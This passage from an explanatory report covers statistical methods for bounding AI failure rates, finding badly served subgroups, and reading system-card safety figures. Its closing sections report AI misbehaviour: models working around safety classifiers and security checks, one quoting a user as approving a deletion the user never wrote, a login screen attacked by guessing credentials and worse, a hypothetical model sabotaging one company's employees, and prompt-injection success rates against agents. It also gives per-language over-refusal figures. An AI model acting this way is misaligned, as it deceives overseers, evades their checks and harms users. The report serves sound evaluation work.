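Here m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 tests give as much information as about 545 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. If all the versions of a request always pass or fail together, the tests are equivalent to 300 independent ones, and the limit is 1%.

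*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, allows for this by resampling whole families of related prompts. It draws original requests at random 2,000 times, along with all their translations and variants, and recalculates the failure rate each time. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. This doesn't work when there are no failures, because every resample has a failure rate of zero. A cautious evaluator can then apply the rule of three to the number of families.

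Repeating a test question gives a precise measure of a model's accuracy on that question but little information about its accuracy on others. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. In its example, a set of models scored about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy results, the table results varied less between attempts at the same question but more between different questions. An evaluator would therefore learn more by adding new table questions than by repeating the old ones.

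Tests of agents raise a similar problem, because an early mistake can affect every later step. For this reason, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that start in a fresh session. It is safer to count a session of 200 actions without a failure as one test than as 200.

### Grader error

The limits also assume that the grader recognises every failure. If it catches only a fraction s of them, n tests with no detected failures give a limit of 3 / (ns). With 3,000 tests and a grader that catches half of the failures in some language, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The evaluator would need 6,000 tests with no detected failures to get back to 0.1%, or about 13,800 with the correction for 50 groups.

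False alarms cause more trouble when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 80% of failures but also flags 1% of acceptable replies. It will flag about 1.08% of replies, more than ten times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct such a figure by having people grade a separate set of replies, which gives estimates of both kinds of error. In terms of failures, the correction is

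true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

where f is the fraction of acceptable replies that the grader flags. But f has its own margin of error. If people check 1,000 acceptable replies and find that the grader flagged ten, the estimate of 1% could easily be off by 0.6 points, six times the failure rate that the evaluator is trying to measure. For rare failures, it is better to have people check every flagged reply, which removes the false alarms, and then estimate separately how many failures the grader missed.

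The correction also has to use the grader's error rates for the same group. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of human-checked replies for different models when the grader's accuracy varies by model. The same reasoning applies to languages, since the joint government tests found very different grading error rates in Japanese and Kiswahili.

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses the automated grader on every reply and has people grade a random sample. Suppose the grader flags 3% of a group's 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 500, it flags 15 replies and people find 20 failures. The grader's count is too low by 5 in 500, or one percentage point, so the corrected rate is 4%. This rate is right on average even if the grader is poor, but it will be imprecise in a group with few human-graded replies. Kawano and colleagues use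 a version of this method to produce the input to their hierarchical model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that many AI evaluations still use uncorrected grader scores or give no margin of error.

### Very rare failures

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million requires three million tests without a failure. Some researchers avoid running so many tests by estimating each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's reply to it will show a particular behaviour. Unlike a single pass or fail result, this probability can show a small risk before any failure has occurred.

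Jones and colleagues use the riskiest prompts in a small test set to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger one. They fit a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities on a suitable scale, then extend it. Along that line, the negative logarithm of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 0.1%. The negative logarithm falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Reducing 6.9 by a quarter gives a forecast of about 0.6% for the riskiest one in 10,000 prompts, and reducing the result by a quarter again gives about 2% for the riskiest one in 100,000.

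For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The largest simulated deployments had at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test sets.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. In the experiments, a language model wrote both sets, so the assumption held by design. Even when it holds, the forecast can be wrong if the test set contains no queries from a small group. The line would then describe how risk rises among everyone else's queries and could badly underestimate that group's risk.

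Angell and colleagues sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the real model divided by that under the unsafe one. If a harmful reply has a 20% chance under the unsafe model and a 0.01% chance under the real one, each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of a failure. With 500 samples, this method, called *importance sampling*, can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

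The experiments used fixed lists of queries, including 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, and assumed nothing about how often real users send them. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the 313 requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Rewording a request could also change the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobia, an ordinary rewording raised the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. People who phrase requests in an unusual way could therefore be a high-risk group even if they ask for the same things as everyone else.

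Angell and colleagues also used some of the queries to predict the worst risk among the rest, with good results. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so most requests probably had versions in both sets. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent four models the same set of about 225 prompts, five from each category of risk, and repeated each prompt up to 100 times. With three replies per prompt, 82% of prompt-model pairs showed no failures, and a few prompts accounted for most of the failures. More replies revealed occasional failures on prompts that had seemed safe, and the estimated failure rates for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 replies. Some models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to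 a factor of two.

Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times underestimates the risk. This is true of many individual prompts, since one that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three tests. But it isn't true of the average over all the prompts, because the few that happen to fail make up for the ones that happen to pass. A short test still can't identify the prompts that fail occasionally.

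The study gives every category of risk the same number of prompts, so its averages describe an even mix of categories rather than the mix that users send. It also treats every reply as an independent test, which is reasonable for estimating the failure rate on one prompt, but five prompts give little information about a whole category. Even if a model never failed on those five, the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% confidence limit of 45%, meaning that up to 45% of the other prompts in that category could still cause failures. The evaluator can lower that limit only by adding new prompts, not by repeating the old ones.

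## Finding failing groups that nobody has named

Evaluators can divide their tests between groups only after they have listed the groups. Most lists start with demographic features such as age, sex and country, but failures may depend on a combination of features instead. Suppose an assistant fails in 2% of short English conversations and 2% of long Spanish ones, and never in long English or short Spanish ones. If all four kinds are equally common, the failure rate is 1% for short conversations, long ones, English ones and Spanish ones, so a report of these four rates would not reveal that all the failures occur in half of the conversations.

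Failures may also follow a feature that nobody recorded, like the chest drains that a radiologist noticed only by reading through a model's mistakes.

Testing every combination of feature values isn't practical. If there are k features with v possible values each, the number of groups defined by j features is the number of ways to choose j of the k features, multiplied by vʲ. The table applies this formula to 20 features with five equally common values each.

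| Features combined | Number of groups | Average share of use | Average tests per group, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 4% | 400 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 0.8% | 80 |
| 4 | 3.0 million | 0.16% | 16 |
| 5 | 48 million | 0.03% | 3 |

Search methods start from the test results and look for clusters of failures. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares these searches with ordinary checks of recorded groups in medical imaging, and reports that the searches found performance gaps in both synthetic and real data.

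### Searching over recorded labels

When every test has labels, software can search combinations of labels for high failure rates. It can skip most combinations, because a group never has more failures than a larger group that contains it. Suppose an evaluator only considers groups with at least ten failures. If long conversations had only three failures, the software can skip every combination that includes long conversations.

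*Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on auditing language model failures, names two tools that look for failing groups among combinations of labeled features. SliceLine uses linear algebra to search many combinations quickly. SliceFinder limits false alarms with *alpha-investing*, in which each group tested uses up part of an allowance for error and each discovery adds some back. Neither tool can find a group whose defining feature has no label.

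### Clustering a model's internal features

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, a paper first released in 2020, describe a method called George that needs no group labels. It is meant for classifiers with coarse categories, such as one that sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant, and has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the coarse categories.
2. Record the activations in its second-to-last layer for each image, and compress them to a few dimensions.
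3. Within each category, sort images with similar activations into clusters.
4. Measure accuracy in each cluster, and use the lowest figure as an estimate for the worst group.
5. Train a new classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster.

Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare groups with the most failures. The researchers therefore made more clusters than seemed necessary and discarded the ones that looked spurious.

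The activations are likely to reveal failing groups because a classifier computes its answer from them. If two groups in the same category had identical patterns of activations, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore means that the patterns differ, and a large difference makes the groups easier to separate.

The researchers tested George on groups whose true labels they knew but withheld from the method. The table shows the results for the ordinary classifier from step 1.

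| Task | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Blond hair or not | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Digits below 5, or 5 and above | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

Accuracy on the worst cluster was a much better warning than overall accuracy, but on two of the three tasks it was higher than accuracy on the worst group. One reason is that the clusters mixed different groups together. In the hair task, where the classifier did worst on blond men, one cluster reliably captured at least 88% of them, but they could make up as little as 14% of that cluster. If a group that fails half the time makes up 14% of a cluster, and the rest of the cluster fails 1% of the time, the cluster's failure rate is only about 8%.

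George also found a group that the researchers were not looking for. Nearly half of the benign skin images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, George split off a cluster of benign images without patches in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without patches and 0.875 for the biopsy cases, which doctors had also found harder to judge. Retraining on the clusters did not improve performance on the biopsy cases, though it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird images from 63.3% to 76.2%.

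Evaluators can cluster a language model's prompts by meaning, but a cluster may then mix successes and failures. Clustering by the model's outputs can instead group unrelated prompts. *AIA²* (2026) combines the two to find similar content on which a model makes similar mistakes. *FailureScope* (2026) mostly groups tasks by which models fail on them. This produced 25 clusters, most of which drew on more than one benchmark. The clusters were not well separated, scoring 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1, but randomly shuffling each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times didn't produce clusters as distinct as these.

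### Describing a cluster in words

A developer who wants to test more examples like those in a cluster needs to know what they share. Language models can suggest a description. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines two ways of doing this: giving the language model all the failures at once, or clustering the examples first and asking for a description of each cluster. *ProbeLLM* (2026) gives the language model typical failures from a cluster and failures near its edge, each paired for contrast with the most similar task that went well.

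Comparing failed conversations with successful ones matters because a description can fit most of a cluster of failures without identifying a group that fails often. Suppose 35 of the 40 failed conversations in a cluster mention spreadsheets. If 2,000 conversations mention spreadsheets in total and only those 35 failed, the failure rate for that group is under 2%. The cause may be something narrower, such as merged cells.

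People also misjudge which groups a model fails on. In a study of image models, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), participants looked at clusters of images and described where they thought the model did badly. Even when a description matched most images in a cluster, the model didn't necessarily do badly across all the images that fit it. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same cluster.

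### When better models do worse

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where models with better records did worse in a new setting, the opposite of what a developer choosing between models usually expects. They trained 1,800 classifiers on four collections of chest x-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection.

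The researchers recorded each classifier's accuracy on familiar data and whether it was right about each new image. Their method, OODSelect, searches the new images for a subset of a preset size on which classifiers that are more accurate on familiar data tend to do worse. It gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset as negative as possible.

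Over all the new images, the correlation was 0.86, but in a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60. Jarvis (2026) described this result in an MIT article, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, writing that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at a second.

The 75% is the size of the subset, and the classifiers may have been right about most of those images. Suppose model A has a better record than model B, and both then see 100 patients at a new hospital. Among 75 of them, A is correct for 60 and B for 63. Among the other 25, A is correct for 23 and B for 15. A is correct for more patients overall, 83 to B's 78. It is less accurate than B for three quarters of the patients, but still correct for 80% of that subset. A correlation of −0.60 is also only a tendency, so some classifiers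 with good records did well on the subset.

Anyone free to choose the examples can find some on which a good model does worse than a weaker one. The researchers guarded against this by using one set of classifiers to select the images and another to measure the correlation. The result held, though more weakly, when the two sets had different architectures. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that classifiers most often got wrong, so OODSelect was not simply collecting difficult images.

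These checks used new classifiers but the same images. A hospital that wants to protect its next patients needs a rule for recognising who belongs to the subset, and OODSelect supplies only a list of images. The known differences were modest. A label for less common conditions of the lung's lining applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images. When the researchers had AI models describe the subsets in other datasets, the descriptions were unreliable. One suggested description for a collection of everyday photographs was "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues point out that some features a model uses may be impossible to put into words. For example, AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest x-ray, and nobody yet knows what they detect.

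The size of the subset also varied widely between datasets, from 6% to about three quarters. The researchers tested general models that handle both images and text, without training them on these tasks, and found no reversal on the same subsets. They don't take this as proof that such models are robust, since the public images may have been in the models' training data. The method needs up to 4,200 classifiers for one dataset, so a company with a handful of large chat models could not copy it directly.

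### Inferring missing labels

Sometimes evaluators know which features might matter but have no record of them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAPRA, a method that estimates missing labels, such as a patient's age band or the quality of an image, from the image itself. CAPRA uses a small set of images with real labels to measure how often its estimates are wrong and to turn each estimate into a probability. It then compares performance along one feature at a time, because most combinations of features would contain too few patients.

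On photographs of the retina, CAPRA's groups matched the patients' real age bands 83.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for clusters based on the images alone. Most of the benefit came from having real labels for 2% to 5% of the data. On chest x-rays, where the feature to match was the direction of the x-ray beam, CAPRA scored 70.5%, slightly below the 72.2% for plain clustering.

Even fairly accurate labels gave poor estimates of the differences between groups. CAPRA's groups had a performance gap of 19.0 points for retina photographs, compared with 4.9 for the real groups, and 10.8 points for skin lesions, compared with 33.4. An evaluator could use inferred labels to decide which feature to investigate, but would need real labels to publish a failure rate. CAPRA also covers only features that someone has thought to include.

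### Confirming a group on fresh data

A search through thousands of groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1% for every group, and an evaluator runs 10,000 tests with the 20 features from the earlier table. Among the 4,750 groups that combine two features, the highest observed failure rate will typically be about 3%. Among the 142,500 groups that combine three, it will typically be about 9%, or seven failures in 80 tests.

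The remedy is to use one set of tests to find a suspect group and another to measure its failure rate. In the example, the AI would fail about 1% of new tests on the unluckiest group. The evaluator has to correct only for the number of groups retested, however many the search covered. *Measurement Under Selection* requires separate tests for every method that uses test results to propose groups.

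Developers need fresh data just as much after trying to fix the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several ways of correcting image classifiers. The researchers chose the best version of each by its average accuracy across groups on one set of images, but that accuracy was consistently lower on a second set. Some groups had only two images in the first set, so if a developer tries enough versions, one will probably get both right by luck.

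### Auditing and searching at the same time

Many evaluators don't have enough data for two rounds. They check perhaps 10 to 50 replies by hand, choose each one based on the last, and stop when they think they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable here, because someone who tests after every reply will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what such an audit can establish.

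They set up two competing *null hypotheses*, claims that stand until the evidence is strong enough to reject them:

- **The model's hypothesis** is that every group above a chosen size, such as 5% of use, meets a minimum success rate. Rejecting it means that a failing group exists.
- **The auditor's hypothesis** is that the auditor's way of searching will settle on a failing group within a set number of tests. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

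To test the model's hypothesis, the auditor makes a series of imaginary bets, starting with $1. Before each test, the auditor picks a group and bets that its success rate is below the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 85%, and the auditor suspects that the real rate is 60%. A failure multiplies the money by 0.40 / 0.15, or about 2.67, and a success multiplies it by 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.71. If the true rate is exactly 85%, the bet is fair:

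0.15 × (0.40 / 0.15) + 0.85 × (0.60 / 0.85) = 1

If the true rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. So when every group meets the minimum, no way of choosing groups can make the money grow on average, and the chance that a starting $1 ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who gets to $20 can reject the hypothesis that every group meets the minimum, with at most a 5% risk of error. Six failures in 14 tests would be enough, since they turn $1 into about $22. The auditor can change groups or stop at any time, because each bet is placed before the test result is known, which in effect makes every test fresh data.

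Passing a model takes longer because, as Zhou and colleagues prove, no valid statistical test can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before the set number of tests is complete. An audit about to find a failing group on its 40th test may look exactly like one that will never find any. Once the set number is complete, the auditor starts a second series of bets, this time that the chosen groups do meet the minimum.

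Passing an audit is weak evidence that a model has no failing groups if the audit searched poorly. The researchers simulated a model that did badly on chemistry questions and audited it in several ways. In the adaptive audit, a small neural network predicted from each question's text whether the model would answer correctly, updated its predictions after every result, and chose the next test from the questions the model seemed most likely to get wrong. This method found the problem much more often than sampling plans fixed in advance, which frequently passed the flawed model. An auditor who already knew about the chemistry problem could prove it in 15 to 25 tests. Even if a search is certain to reach a failing group eventually, a pass proves that no such group exists only as the number of tests grows without limit.

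The researchers also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category, and 11 of its 28 categories fell below the chosen minimum of 83%. The adaptive audit concentrated on the weak categories without having their accuracy figures, although the text it analysed included each category's definition, which provided a clue. A group would be much harder to detect if its members wrote like everyone else, or if it accounted for far less than the 5% of use in these experiments.

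### Hard questions and badly served groups

In this audit, any large enough set of prompts counts as a group, including the hardest 5%. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the failure rate on that hardest 5% reaches the limit r / w, so the success rate there falls below 85% whenever the pooled failure rate is above 0.75%. A model can therefore break the rule without treating any kind of person worse than another.

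Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, found that high-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. They gave 34 models 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology. A radiologist had marked the wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. Without reference material, the models made high-risk errors 12.0% of the time on average, but on the 15 worst questions the rate ranged from 52.9% to 97.1%. Those questions were 7.5% of the test and accounted for about 46% of all the high-risk errors.

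The models also tended to fail on the same questions, and all 34 got the hardest one wrong. When the researchers grouped models in threes and took a majority vote, all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions on average. A hospital that used a second model to check the first would get false reassurance on those questions.

But this study had no users, so it can't show that the models serve any group of people badly. Models can get hard questions wrong no matter who asks them. To tell whether a group is badly served or just asks hard questions, evaluators can run an experiment like the one with user descriptions, in which less educated users got worse answers than other people did to the same questions.

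A model's failures on hard questions can still harm one group far more than others. Suppose a model fails on 60% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones, whoever is asking. If a third of the questions from people with a rare lung disease are hard, compared with 1% of everyone else's, the model fails on about 21% of the patients' questions and 1.6% of everyone else's. These failures harm the patients just as much even though the model would be equally likely to fail if anyone else asked the same questions.

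The right remedy depends on why a model fails a group. Sohoni and colleagues separate groups that are inherently hard, where even the best possible classifier would make many errors, from groups that a model fails because they were rare in its training data. Giving the rare group more weight in training can help only with the second problem. In the radiology study, the models often lacked information, since a short explanation from a clinician cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinician knew the right answer when writing it, so this reduction is the most that good reference material could achieve. Automatic searches of a radiology website reduced the rate only to about 10%.

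### Groups missing from the data

These methods can only find groups that appear in their data. George can't cluster patients who are missing from the dataset, and an adaptive audit can't sample conversations that aren't in the log. Most of the methods also need to know which replies failed. If an automated grader passes harmful replies in Telugu, those methods will miss the failures.

Evaluators can write test cases for people they think are missing, or have a language model generate them. Zhou and colleagues warn that the results describe only the generated cases. A failing group found this way may be much rarer in real use than in the test, and a pass may just mean that the generator never produced the right kind of request. Someone still has to suspect the group exists. If blind users gave up on an assistant in its first week because it didn't work with their screen readers, the developer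 is more likely to learn about it by asking them than by searching the conversations of the people who stayed.

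## Which residual-risk claims each kind of report supports

After testing a model, a developer has to decide what to say publicly about the remaining risk. The same test results can fully support one claim and give almost no support to another, depending on which groups and mixes of users each claim covers.

Suppose an AI assistant's developer has people grade a random sample of 100,000 conversations from March, and they find 80 failures. The measured failure rate is 0.08%, with a 95% upper limit just under 0.1%. The developer also tests the assistant separately in English and nine other languages. The table lists five kinds of claim, from weakest to strongest.

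| Kind of claim | What the developer could say | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | "In March, our assistant failed in at most 0.1% of conversations." | A higher failure rate across all of March's conversations |
| Limit for large groups | "No group with at least 5% of March's conversations had a failure rate above 2%." | One group of that size with a higher rate |
| Limits for named groups | "The failure rate is at most 0.1% in English and at most 0.5% in each of nine other listed languages." | A higher rate in any of the ten languages |
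| Limit for a range of mixes | "The overall failure rate will stay below 0.4% while at least 60% of use is in English and at most 0.1% is in unlisted languages." | A higher overall rate in a month that meets both conditions |
| No group with a high rate | "We searched combinations of language, topic and length, and found no group with at least 0.5% of use and a failure rate above 5%." | One such group |

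A claim that the pooled failure rate is low needs a random sample of real use, a fixed test, and a grader whose errors the developer has measured. The claim could still be true if half of Welsh speakers' conversations contained a failure, as long as those conversations were a small enough share of the total.

The limit for large groups needs no further tests, because it is the pooled limit divided by the group's share (0.1% / 5% = 2%). If a group's failure rate were above its limit, the pooled rate would be above the pooled limit too. The group limit is still worth publishing because it shows how high the failure rate in a small group could be even when the pooled rate is low.

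Claims about named groups need separate tests of each group. With a correction for making ten claims at once, the developer needs about 5,300 tests without a failure in English and 1,060 in each of the other languages, and more in any language where a test fails. Each limit applies to the average failure rate across everyone who uses that language, so people who write Hindi in Latin letters could have a failure rate much higher than the Hindi limit.

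To set a limit for a range of mixes, the developer combines the named limits with the worst case for everyone else. At the edge of the permitted range, the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.399 × 0.5% + 0.001 × 100% ≈ 0.36%

More than a quarter of this limit comes from the 0.1% of use in languages that nobody tested. If those languages grew to 1% of use, the limit would rise to about 1.26%. The developer therefore has to track which languages people use after release and withdraw the claim if the mix leaves the range. The claim also assumes that the failure rate within each language stays the same.

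Testing cannot show that no group of any kind has a high failure rate. If any set of conversations counts as a group, the 80 failed conversations are a group with a failure rate of 100%, so the claim is false for any model that has ever failed. The developer has to say which features can define a group, how small a group can be, and how it searched. The sentence in the table reports the result of that search, so its reliability depends on how good the search was.

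### The Claude Fable 5.1 system card

For its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of them through the API with no system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and to 99.53% with the claude.ai system prompt.

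These rates pool results across a mix of test requests. They support a claim such as "On our September 2026 set of harmful requests, the model helped with the harm about 5.3% of the time when it had no system prompt." They don't describe ordinary users, most of whom never send such requests. They also don't describe the finished product, because Anthropic ran the tests without the extra safeguards it adds in production. The grading was also deliberately strict, and many failing replies discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

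The bound r / w shows how concentrated the failures could be. The table gives the highest possible failure rates if every language and policy area had equal weight.

| Where all the failures could be | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 37% | 3.3% |
| One policy area | 85% | 7.5% |
| One policy area in one language | 100% | 53% |

It is reasonable to assume that the overall rate weights the languages equally. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a separate rate for each of the same seven languages. For all five models compared there, the simple average of the seven rates is within 0.01 points of the published overall rate.

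There is no sign that Fable 5.1 fails 37% of the time in any language, but readers can't rule it out from the card because Section 4, which covers these safety tests, has no per-language table. The card gives more detail about subjects. On the API, Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 1.67 points below Claude Opus 5's, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to requests about illegal substances. If the 16 policy areas had equal weight, Fable 5.1's failure rate on that subject must have been more than 13 points higher than Opus 5's.

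*Section 8*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an earlier model gave harmless replies to 97.84% of harmful requests overall but failed on more than 25% of those about illegal substances. Results differed little between languages, so a breakdown by language alone would not have revealed the problem.

Results for a single subject can also hide a weakness in longer conversations. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm on the API. When another model played a user over several turns, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of the conversations (±14 points). The claude.ai instructions raised this to 94%. The simulated conversations were meant to be difficult, so their 40% failure rate isn't the rate among real people in crisis. But a company that builds a support service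 on the API without similar instructions should not rely on the 99.30% result.

### Per-language results in other reports

The February card shows what information readers lose when a developer publishes only the pooled rate. The table gives the card's results for two models as failure rates. A harmful reply is one that helped with a harmful request, and a refusal is a failure to answer a harmless request.

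| Language | Sonnet 4.6: harmful replies | Sonnet 4.6: refusals | Opus 4.6: harmful replies | Opus 4.6: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61% | 0.21% | 0.90% | 0.35% |
| Arabic | 0.50% | 0.45% | 0.13% | 1.08% |
| Mandarin | 0.71% | 0.34% | 0.37% | 0.52% |
| French | 0.72% | 0.24% | 0.29% | 0.51% |
| Korean | 0.69% | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.80% |
| Russian | 0.90% | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.33% |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 0.94% | 0.23% | 1.03% |
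| All seven | 0.62% | 0.41% | 0.37% | 0.66% |

From Sonnet 4.6's pooled rate alone, a reader could conclude only that no language had more than 4.3% harmful replies. The table shows that the highest rate for any language was 0.90%. For both models, the language with the fewest harmful replies also had the most refusals (Hindi for Sonnet 4.6, Arabic for Opus 4.6). In a report that counted only harmful replies, Hindi speakers would look like the group Sonnet 4.6 served best.

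Anthropic left out the margins of error for individual languages. The margin on Sonnet 4.6's overall refusal rate was 0.05 points, which suggests a margin of roughly 0.2 points for Hindi if the languages had equal numbers of tests. The gap between Hindi and English is therefore probably real, but the smaller differences in the table may not be.

Anthropic has since published less detail on this test. The July 2026 card for Opus 5 and the Fable 5.1 card give only pooled rates for the same seven languages. Anthropic's (2026) summaries of selected results for three later models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, contain no safety rates by language. Yet the company can clearly produce such figures, since its *Multilingual support* page gives a separate capability score for each language, including Swahili and Yoruba, which are missing from the seven-language safety test. The page also states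 that each score leaves out at most 1.7% of the questions.

Pooled rates from different cards are also hard to compare. For Fable 5 on claude.ai, Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 98.51% in the Opus 5 card and 99.54% in the Fable 5.1 card, so the reported failure rate fell by about two thirds between July and September. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its evaluations. The API rate for the same model was 96.94% in both cards, so easier requests probably do not explain the change. A developer who publishes a failure rate needs to state which versions of the test and the product's instructions it used.

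Anthropic does break down some other safety results. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1% of cases overall, 0.2% of coding cases, and 24.4% of cases where the agent operated a computer through its screen. The 24.4% figure is the relevant one for someone choosing Haiku 5.5 to fill in web forms.

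The Fable 5.1 card reports an even sharper split in one coding test, where an automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of 8,000 attempts with Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection switched off. The cybersecurity classifier had sent about 64% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded about 88% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered, but never on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. People whose work often triggers the classifier could therefore be much more exposed to these attacks than other users. With the protections on, the overall success rate fell to 12.80%.

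Other organisations also publish pooled scores. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, Mowshowitz discusses a test on which GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, and complains that OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what it measured. If readers don't know what counted as a failure or which requests OpenAI used, they can't use either score to support even a claim about the pooled failure rate.

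MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, is clearer about the limits of its AILuminate test. A model earns the top grade if it gives harmful replies to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. MLCommons states that version 1.0 covers text conversations in English with people who have malicious or vulnerable intent and at most moderate knowledge. A careful reader would therefore know that a model could earn the top grade and still give a harmful reply to every dangerous request in Hindi.

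### "Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions"

The Fable 5.1 card also reports how often the model got around restrictions when Anthropic used it internally. Anthropic's automated monitoring found that the model worked around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs from the model) and tried to get past faulty security checks in fewer than 0.01%. In one case, the model quoted the user as approving a deletion, but the user had never written those words.

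These figures support a claim about the overall failure rate across Anthropic's internal traffic, which includes evaluations as well as staff use. They depend on what the monitoring can detect. Customers use the model for different things than Anthropic does, so the figures don't put an upper limit on the failure rate among customers.

Even within Anthropic, the overall rate puts only a weak upper limit on the failure rate for a small group. Bypassing a security check is useful to the model only when the check blocks it. If checks block the model in 0.1% of completions, an overall rate of 0.01% would allow bypass attempts in up to 10% of those completions. If checks block it in only 0.01%, the model could try every time. To find the actual rate, Anthropic would have to count how often a check blocked the model and the model did not try to bypass it.

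The rate per session could be much higher. With 200 completions in each session, up to 2% of sessions could contain a failure.

### Failures that a group's features trigger

The failures discussed so far could be ordinary mistakes that happen to be more common in one group. A model may instead have a *disposition*, a standing tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. The therapy chatbot that encouraged harmful habits only in users who liked red had learned one. If a model misbehaves always and only when a trigger is present, its pooled failure rate equals the share of tests that contain the trigger. A low rate then shows that the trigger was rare in the tests, but not how the model will treat the people who set it off.

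When tests rarely or never include the users who trigger a failure, clean results barely lower the chance that the model has it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has learned to sabotage work for employees of one company. If it has, it does so in half of its conversations with them, and one in a million of all its conversations is with an employee of that company. After 100,000 randomly chosen conversations with no sabotage, the chance is still about 4.8%. After ten conversations with the company's employees and no sabotage, it would be about 0.005%, but to run that test the evaluator has to suspect the right company.

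Anthropic found a real but much milder disposition while training the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A small fraction of the training tasks showed the model a login screen without providing a password, and some of these tasks rewarded guessing. Anthropic then built a test that also had a login screen and no password. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the login details in every run, as did all the other released Claude models tested. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways to get past the login screen.

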